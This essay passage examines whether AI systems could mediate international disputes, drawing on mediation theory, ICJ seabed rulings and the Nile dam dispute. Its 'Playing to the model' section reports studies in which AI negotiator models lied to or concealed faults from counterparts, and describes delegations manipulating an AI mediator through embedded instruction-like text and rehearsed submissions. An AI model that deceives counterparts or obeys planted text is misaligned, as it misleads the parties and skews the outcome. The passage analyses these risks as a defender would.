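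In 1982, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler that Britain would fight for the Falklands. The warning was true, but the ruler didn't believe it. In 1999, the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, accepted NATO's terms after a Russian envoy told him to take the threat of invasion seriously. Kydd attributes the difference to the mediators' sympathies, since Haig favoured Britain and Russia favoured Serbia. But NATO had also been bombing Serbia for over two months, which must have helped persuade Milošević. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, a 2006 study by Rauchhaus, finds that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones.

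Kydd's argument implies that if developers reward an AI mediator for the number of agreements it gets signed, governments will have good reason to ignore its warnings, even if it is neutral between them.

### What an AI would change

An AI could follow a fixed rule more reliably than a diplomat. Kydd objected that the mediator in this branch of economics is an "automaton", which must sometimes let a conflict happen even when it has enough information to prevent it. A human mediator who wants peace could not credibly promise to do that, but software could be credibly bound to such a rule if the rule were public and nobody could restart the talks after the software withdrew. It is unclear whether the UN would ever use a system designed to let some wars happen.

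Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested such an automaton in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*. Pairs of volunteers played a version of the game with strong and weak sides. A computer applied the best rule, which the players knew. The players admitted weakness more often to the computer than to each other, as the theory predicts, but didn't reach peace more often.

One reason is that the best rule leaves no margin for error. In the example above, a strong side offered half is exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting. If even a few weak players claim to be strong, a rival that claims to be strong is more likely to be weak than the rule assumed, and the strong side does better by fighting. A practical system would need to offer strong sides a little more than the theory requires, which raises the theoretical risk of war.

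Independent checks look like a clearer advantage. An AI could compare B's claims with satellite images of its fields, trade records and years of river data, for every plan and every district. This would catch much of the exaggeration that made Q win. The checks are less useful for telling the states things they don't know about each other, since A and C can buy the same images. Fey and Ramsay also point out that satellite images don't reveal resolve or a leader's hidden constraints.

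Secrecy could improve too. Separate copies of a model could interview each delegation, pass on only the figures needed for a proposal, and then delete the conversation, whereas a human envoy can't forget what C's minister said. But C has to trust whoever runs the computers, and it would be unwise to confide in a system that A's companies or intelligence services could read. The order of the talks also matters. Yang and Nyarko argue that a secret is safer to share once the sides have fixed the price.

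Governments may not know what a plan is worth to them, and an AI's patience would help with this. C's ministry might need weeks to work out what a smaller catch would mean for its ports. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who proposes terms while privately helping each side gradually discover its own value. It shows that this process can always lead to an efficient settlement, while a single round of reports can't always do so. The process avoids the problem of the water sale because the parties don't begin with a fixed figure to hide.

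An AI can also handle many issues at once, and a state that must choose between more water in June and lower tariffs reveals some of its priorities. Kydd notes that a mediator might also favour A on one issue and B on another, and so be credible to both. But current models may not be good at using what they learn. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bargain over several issues at once. The agents understood the other side's preferences accurately, yet their deals depended mostly on the opening offers. These agents were negotiators, but a mediator with the same weakness would reward whichever delegation opened with the most extreme demand.

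### Playing to the model

Delegations will probably use AI to write their submissions, and these systems distort the truth when it helps their side. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), every model that played a seller concealed a known transmission fault when admitting it would have hurt the sale. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a seller run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted $1.29 but called $1.95 a fair price. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) let four models publicly announce their move in a game and then choose again. Their average lying rates ranged from 54 percent for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

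Lying also helped slightly. Across 3,270 negotiations in *PieArena* (2026), a side that told one more lie per message than its opponent got a share about 3 percentage points larger. None of these models was reporting to a mediator, which might catch more lies than an opponent would. A small model that monitored the sellers in *Thinking Out Loud* flagged 83 to 179 deceptive events per 100 negotiations, but delegations are unlikely to let a mediator monitor their own AIs this way.

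A government can also influence the mediator without stating anything false. Language models respond to wording, order, length and repetition, and a submission might contain text that the model treats as an instruction instead of evidence. Yang and Nyarko cite earlier research in which people exploited AI negotiators with adversarial prompts and persistence. Good writing can sway a human mediator too, but a delegation could test a thousand drafts on an AI model before the talks begin, which it can't do with a human.

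A delegation could rehearse its submission if it had a copy of the mediator's AI model, or one that behaves similarly. It could vary its claims and phrasing, see which version moves the proposal furthest towards its favourite plan, and submit only that one. This removes much of the guesswork that makes manipulation risky under an ordinary voting rule. It also favours states with more computing power and engineers, so A would probably rehearse better than C.

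Keeping the model secret would make rehearsal harder, but it would also stop governments from checking that the mediator treats them equally. A better defence is to split the work between the language model and a simple published formula. The model would turn each submission into a short list of factual claims in a standard form, which the other delegations and independent experts could dispute. The formula would then rank the plans. Clever phrasing could still affect the list, but the delegations could see where it had.

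Governments could still practice with the mediator's formula beforehand, so its design matters. If the mediator adds up reported gains, B will learn from practice how much to exaggerate. If it takes the middle of the three states' ideal water releases, B can run the program as often as it likes and will never find a false report that gets it a better result than an honest one.

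## Who may set the weights, and would states abide by the result?

Even a mediator that nobody can mislead is useless if states refuse to work with it. Article 33 of the UN Charter requires states in a dispute that could endanger peace to try negotiation, mediation, arbitration, a court or "other peaceful means of their own choice". An AI could be used in several of these, but no state has to accept its involvement.

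### What a court may weigh

The International Court of Justice decides disputes between states that have accepted its authority. Article 38 of its Statute requires it to apply international law. It may instead decide by general fairness, which lawyers call *ex aequo et bono*, but only if the parties agree, and it has never decided a case this way. If an AI adjudicator worked under the same rule, states would have to consent both to the adjudicator and to its setting the law aside before it could add up their people's gains.

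The law sometimes requires weighing too, but it restricts what a court may count. When Tunisia and Libya disagreed about how to divide the seabed between them, Tunisia argued that it deserved more because it was poorer. In *Continental Shelf (Judgment)* (1982), the International Court of Justice refused to consider this, because "a country might be poor today and become rich tomorrow", but said that oil wells in the disputed area might count. The court wrote that its task was "very far from being an exercise of discretion or conciliation", and that it wasn't a matter of distributive justice either.

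The International Court of Justice (1985) heard more of these arguments when Libya and Malta disputed the seabed between them. Libya wanted credit for its larger landmass. Malta pointed to its lack of energy resources, and also argued that because sovereign states are equal, the boundary should run halfway between the coasts. The judges rejected all three arguments. They held that states are equally entitled to a share of the seabed, but that the shares need not be the same size.

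Libya's relevant coast was about eight times as long as Malta's, so the judges moved the halfway line 18 nautical miles towards Malta. The two countries are about 180 nautical miles apart, so Malta's share reaches about 40 percent of the way to Libya. If the judges had divided the area strictly by length of coast, Malta would have received about a ninth of it.

For rivers, by contrast, Article 6 of the UN's 1997 convention lists "the population dependent on the watercourse" as a relevant factor. Under Article 10, no use of the water has automatic priority, but states must give special regard to "vital human needs" when uses conflict. The negotiators recorded that these needs meant enough water to drink and to grow food to prevent starvation.

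This comes fairly close to stake weighting. In the invented river dispute, it would favour the 25 million people who live off the river, and therefore plan R. But the convention also lists the social and economic needs of each state, which could include cheap electricity for A's cities. The convention also provides for something like a mediator. If negotiations haven't settled a dispute after six months, any party can demand an impartial commission, which establishes the facts and recommends a solution. The parties must consider the recommendation in good faith, but they don't have to accept it.

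Courts give weight to coastlines when they draw sea boundaries and to populations when they divide river water, but neither rule settles how much weight a country should get in general. Part of the difference makes sense because a sea boundary is meant to be permanent and so shouldn't depend on current incomes, whereas states can revise a schedule of water releases when populations or needs change.

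A mediator has more freedom than a court. In the Malta case, the judges accepted that there is "no legal limit to the considerations which States may take account of" when they negotiate, but said this could hardly be true of a court. A mediator could therefore suggest a boundary that favoured Tunisia because it was poor, and Libya would be free to sign.

### The Nile

Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt have a real dispute much like the invented one. In September 2025, Ethiopia inaugurated the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile, near the Sudanese border. Its reservoir can hold about 74 billion cubic metres, one and a half times the river's average yearly flow there. Nearly half of Ethiopians have no electricity. Egypt gets little rain, and the Nile supplies about 90 percent of its fresh water, according to an Ethiopanorama article (2023).

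Egypt and Sudan rely on their 1959 treaty with each other, which gave Egypt 55.5 billion cubic metres of water a year and Sudan 18.5 billion (allAfrica, *Long After Ethiopia Completes GERD, Egypt, Sudan Invoke Nile Water Rights*, 2026). Ethiopia, which took no part in the treaty, considers it void. The table compares the treaty with two simple ways of dividing the same amount, in billions of cubic metres a year. The populations are UN estimates for 2025.

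| State | People (millions) | 1959 treaty | Equal shares | Shares by population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethiopia | 135 | 0 | 24.7 | 32.8 |
| Egypt | 118 | 55.5 | 24.7 | 28.6 |
| Sudan | 52 | 18.5 | 24.7 | 12.6 |

Either way of dividing the water would cut Egypt's share by about half. Neither would make much sense, because Ethiopia has rain and other rivers, and it wants the dam mainly for electricity. Water that passes through the turbines still flows to Sudan and Egypt.

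Counting only the people who depend on the river would restore much of Egypt's share if "depend" means drinking the water and farming with it. If it also covers people waiting for electricity, Ethiopia's count rises by tens of millions. A mediator that followed the 1997 convention would have to choose between these meanings. Egypt and Ethiopia both abstained when the General Assembly adopted the convention, though Ethiopia now uses its language on equitable and reasonable use, and Egypt its language on avoiding significant harm.

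The parties also disagree about which states should take part. Eleven countries share the Nile basin, but Egypt and Sudan insisted in a joint statement on 2 November 2026 that the dispute concerns only Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia. If states were weighted equally, including all eleven would reduce Egypt's share of the total weight from one third to one eleventh.

Talks over the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam resumed in 2023 after a three-year break and stalled again in 2024, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Krizler ve iç çatışmalar* ("Crises and internal conflicts", 2026). Egypt and Sudan want a legally binding agreement on how Ethiopia runs the dam, and Ethiopia says none is needed. Italy offered to mediate around the start of September 2026, but a month later the parties had set no date. Africa Intelligence's *Trump envoy offers new mediation on Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam* (2026) reports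 another American offer and lists earlier attempts to resolve the dispute over the past 15 years by a joint technical committee, the United States, the United Nations and the African Union.

Somalia also tried to mediate, with a proposal that reportedly included an Indian Ocean port for landlocked Ethiopia to use for trade. Egypt's foreign minister said Ethiopia rejected it, according to allAfrica's *Egypt Reveals Somalia's Failed Mediation Effort in Dispute With Ethiopia* (2026), though this is only Egypt's account. An AI could quickly find trades across issues, such as a port for water. But Egypt maintains that the dam and Ethiopia's access to the sea are separate matters, and a mediator can't combine issues that a party insists on keeping apart.

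### A thousand ways to run a dam

Researchers have already used computers to search for a settlement. In *Cooperative adaptive management of the Nile River with climate and socio-economic uncertainties*, Basheer, Nechifor and colleagues (2023) linked models of the river to models of the three economies and ran them under 29 climate projections up to 2045. They wrote the operating rules for Ethiopia's dam as a formula with seven adjustable numbers. One is the dam's normal target for electricity production. Another is how long the reservoir behind Egypt's Aswan dam must stay low before Ethiopia releases extra water.

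An evolutionary algorithm, an older kind of AI than a language model, then tried thousands of settings, keeping and varying the good ones. It pursued nine objectives, three for each country:

| Country | Objectives |
| --- | --- |
| Ethiopia | national income, the dam's yearly electricity, and the power it can supply 90 percent of the time |
| Sudan | national income, hydropower, irrigation |
| Egypt | national income, hydropower, irrigation |

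The search produced 1,032 settings at which no objective could be improved without worsening another. Basheer and colleagues compared them with a draft agreement from talks in 2019 and 2020, which the United States and the World Bank attended as observers. The best setting for Ethiopia could raise its income over the period by up to $15.8 billion compared with the draft. The best settings for Sudan and Egypt could raise their incomes by up to $6.3 billion and $3.0 billion, respectively. Each of these three settings would cost at least one of the other countries money.

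As an example of a compromise, Basheer and colleagues picked a setting that gives every country at least 40 percent of its own best gain. This is close to Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, which makes the smallest such share as large as possible. The rule treats the three states alike, although Ethiopia has more than twice as many people as Sudan. A mediator that maximized the total gain in dollars might well choose a different setting, since Ethiopia has about five times as much to gain as Egypt.

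The compromise is better than the draft for all three countries on average, but Ethiopia rejected the draft and now runs the dam as it likes. The study doesn't show that the compromise would leave Ethiopia better off than it is now, so it may not be a Pareto improvement on no deal. National income can also hide losses in particular places. Some Sudanese farmers plant on land soaked by the yearly flood, and the dam will probably harm them by evening out the flow. Basheer and colleagues say that their method needs to be used alongside others to assess the effects on people along the river.

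They leave the choice to the governments, which would first negotiate the form of the operating rules and the range of each number, and then negotiate over the settings the computer finds. An earlier study of the same dam by Wheeler and colleagues, *Exploring Cooperative Transboundary River Management Strategies for the Eastern Nile Basin* (2018), mixed the two steps, alternating between computer searches and reworking the strategies to overcome technical and political obstacles. Mixing them seems wiser, because a government can hardly know which rules it could accept until it has seen some results.

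### Why would the loser comply?

Libya and Malta complied with the Court's ruling of June 1985, which the judges had adopted by 14 votes to 3. On 10 November 1986 the two governments signed an agreement affirming the ruling, which opened the disputed area to oil exploration, as MEES's *Continental Shelf Agreement Signed* (1986) reported. Compliance was fairly easy for them because neither could drill with confidence until the boundary was settled. It's harder when a state has to stop something it wants to do. In the same year, the United States rejected the Court's judgment that it had unlawfully supported rebels in Nicaragua, then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

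A dam is a harder case than a boundary because Ethiopia would have to comply again in every drought, when holding back water is most tempting. Economists study such problems by asking when states would keep a promise that nobody can enforce. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli 2003; journal version 2006) applies this question to voting.

In one model, a group of states faces a series of proposals. Each proposal works only if every state takes part, and each state privately knows whether it would gain or lose. Suppose three states are each equally likely to support or oppose any proposal. If it goes ahead, a supporter gains 6 points and an opponent loses 4. Two supporters gain more than one opponent loses, so majority rule gives the highest total, an average of 1.75 points per state per decision. Under unanimity, only proposals that all three support go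 ahead, and the average falls to 0.75.

An outvoted state can save 4 points by refusing to take part. If it does, the others stop cooperating, and it loses its average gain from every later decision. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much a government values the next decision compared with the present one. The outvoted state complies if

4 ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × 1.75

which requires δ to be at least 0.70. Below that, majority rule breaks down, and the best the states can do is unanimity, which needs no enforcement because nobody ever acts against their own interest. Requiring a larger majority doesn't help unless it goes all the way to unanimity. An outvoted state would be just as tempted to refuse, and it would have less to lose because fewer good proposals would pass.

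A government has a low δ if it expects to lose office soon or belongs to an organisation that rarely makes decisions. The δ needed for compliance also depends on the subject. If an opponent would lose 8 points instead of 4 on an occasional proposal, it complies when outvoted only if δ is at least 0.82. When δ is between 0.70 and 0.82, states would accept majority rule for ordinary proposals but insist on unanimity for these higher-stakes ones, roughly as the EU does.

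The same reasoning applies to an AI adjudicator. If it decides by adding up gains, a state that loses today has to expect enough from future rulings to make obeying worthwhile. In Maggi and Morelli's model it can expect this, because no state knows which side of the next issue it will be on. But states on the Nile can predict their side, because Ethiopia will always be upstream. An adjudicator that ordered Ethiopia to release water in one drought would probably do so again in the next.

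Compensation could help, as Somalia's port might have. Maggi and Morelli find that payments between states make majority rule easier to sustain, but also give supporters a reason to pose as opponents to get paid. In their conclusion, they suggest that when members differ in power, the best rule may give a veto to those with the least to lose from a breakdown.

In *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations*, Caro-Burnett (2020) develops a version of the model with unequal members. In this version, states can also carry out a proposal in part, so some arrangement is always better than unanimity. The best arrangement shifts voting weight towards states that are tempted to quit, so that every state stays in. Caro-Burnett argues that this resembles the Security Council, where the founders kept a veto and the other members take turns.

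This is a problem for supporters of stake weighting, because the country that depends most on an agreement is often the one least able to leave it, and a rule designed only to prevent walkouts would give that country little weight. Egypt is in this position on the Nile. The models describe which weights might last without enforcement, not which would be fair, but a mediator can't ignore durability if it wants the agreement to survive a drought.

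### Who would set an AI's weights?

The parties could choose the weights themselves for each dispute, which fits the law best. But once the plans are known, choosing a weighting amounts to choosing a plan. A would propose population weighting because it leads to P, while B and C would propose state equality because it leads to Q, so they would still be divided between the two plans.

Agreeing on the weights before anyone draws up a plan would help only a little, because A already knows that it has 100 million people. Applying the same weights to many kinds of dispute would help more, because a government that is upstream on one river may be downstream on another or the small party in a fishing dispute.

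A treaty body could set weights that last for years, as the IMF's members do with their quota formula. States could then predict how the formula would treat them, and they couldn't adjust the weights to suit a particular case. But they would fight over the formula first, and those who disliked it might stay out. A treaty on the Nile that took effect in October 2024 shows how this can happen. Ethiopia and five other upstream states have joined, but Egypt and Sudan have not. Like the 1997 convention, the treaty lists the population that depends on the water as a factor in sharing it, but it also lists each state's contribution to the river's flow, and most of the water that reaches Egypt comes from Ethiopia.

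If neither the parties nor a treaty body sets the weights, they come from the company that trained the model, whether or not it meant to choose any. Tests have already found models treating countries unequally. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published guidelines contain a rule for weighing one country's gain against another's. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people across deep political divides, and asks it to be even-handed. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to describe the significant views on contested questions fairly.

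Both documents are clearer about whose instructions a model should follow. The company's rules come first, and an organisation that builds a service on the model generally has more control over it than the service's users. A UN body running the mediator could therefore write the agreed weights into the model's instructions. But if Egypt's water ministry ran it, Ethiopia's delegates would have only the standing of ordinary users and might not be able to see the instructions.

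The developer also answers to a government. The United States has offered to mediate on the Nile several times, but in 2020 it suspended some aid to Ethiopia because of the dam. Ethiopia could reasonably worry that an American model would reflect American policy, or that Washington could order the company to change it or switch it off during the talks. The parties could avoid the second problem by using a model they can download and run on their own computers, but the model would keep whatever it learned in training, so they would still need to test it.

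### Publish the weights, or show every result?

Once the parties or a treaty body have settled on weights, publishing them would let each government check the mediator's calculations and object in time. An adjudicator would have little choice but to publish the weights, because states expect a tribunal that binds them to give reasons, and the Court's Statute requires its judgments to include them.

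A published weight can be harder to accept than the agreement it produces. The governments of Ethiopia and Egypt might both be able to defend a schedule of water releases at home, but neither could easily defend a document that counts one of its citizens as 0.8 of a foreigner. Governments often agree on terms without agreeing on the principle behind them, as they do with the EU's double majority. A mediator could disclose its weights only to the delegations, but such numbers tend to leak.

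Alternatively, the mediator could show the parties what each weighting leads to and let them choose. On the invented river, it would present all three plans, each labelled with the rule that selects it. This would make it harder to hide a moral judgment inside a recommendation. It could also help people who aren't at the talks. C's government prefers Q, but if the comparison became public, the government would have to explain to its fishers why it had passed over R.

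But the labels could also harden the dispute, because it's harder to give up a principle than some water. A's delegates, who had simply wanted the big dam, could now say they were defending the equal worth of every human being, and C's could reply that they were defending the equality of nations.

Someone also has to choose which results to show. Basheer and colleagues highlighted four of their 1,032 settings. Three favour one country each, so the fourth looks like the natural answer, but a floor of 30 percent instead of 40, or a rule that counted people, would have allowed other compromises. A mediator could let the delegations change the weights themselves to see how much each plan depends on them, though the delegation with the best analysts would probably be the first to find a reasonable-looking formula that gave it what it wanted.
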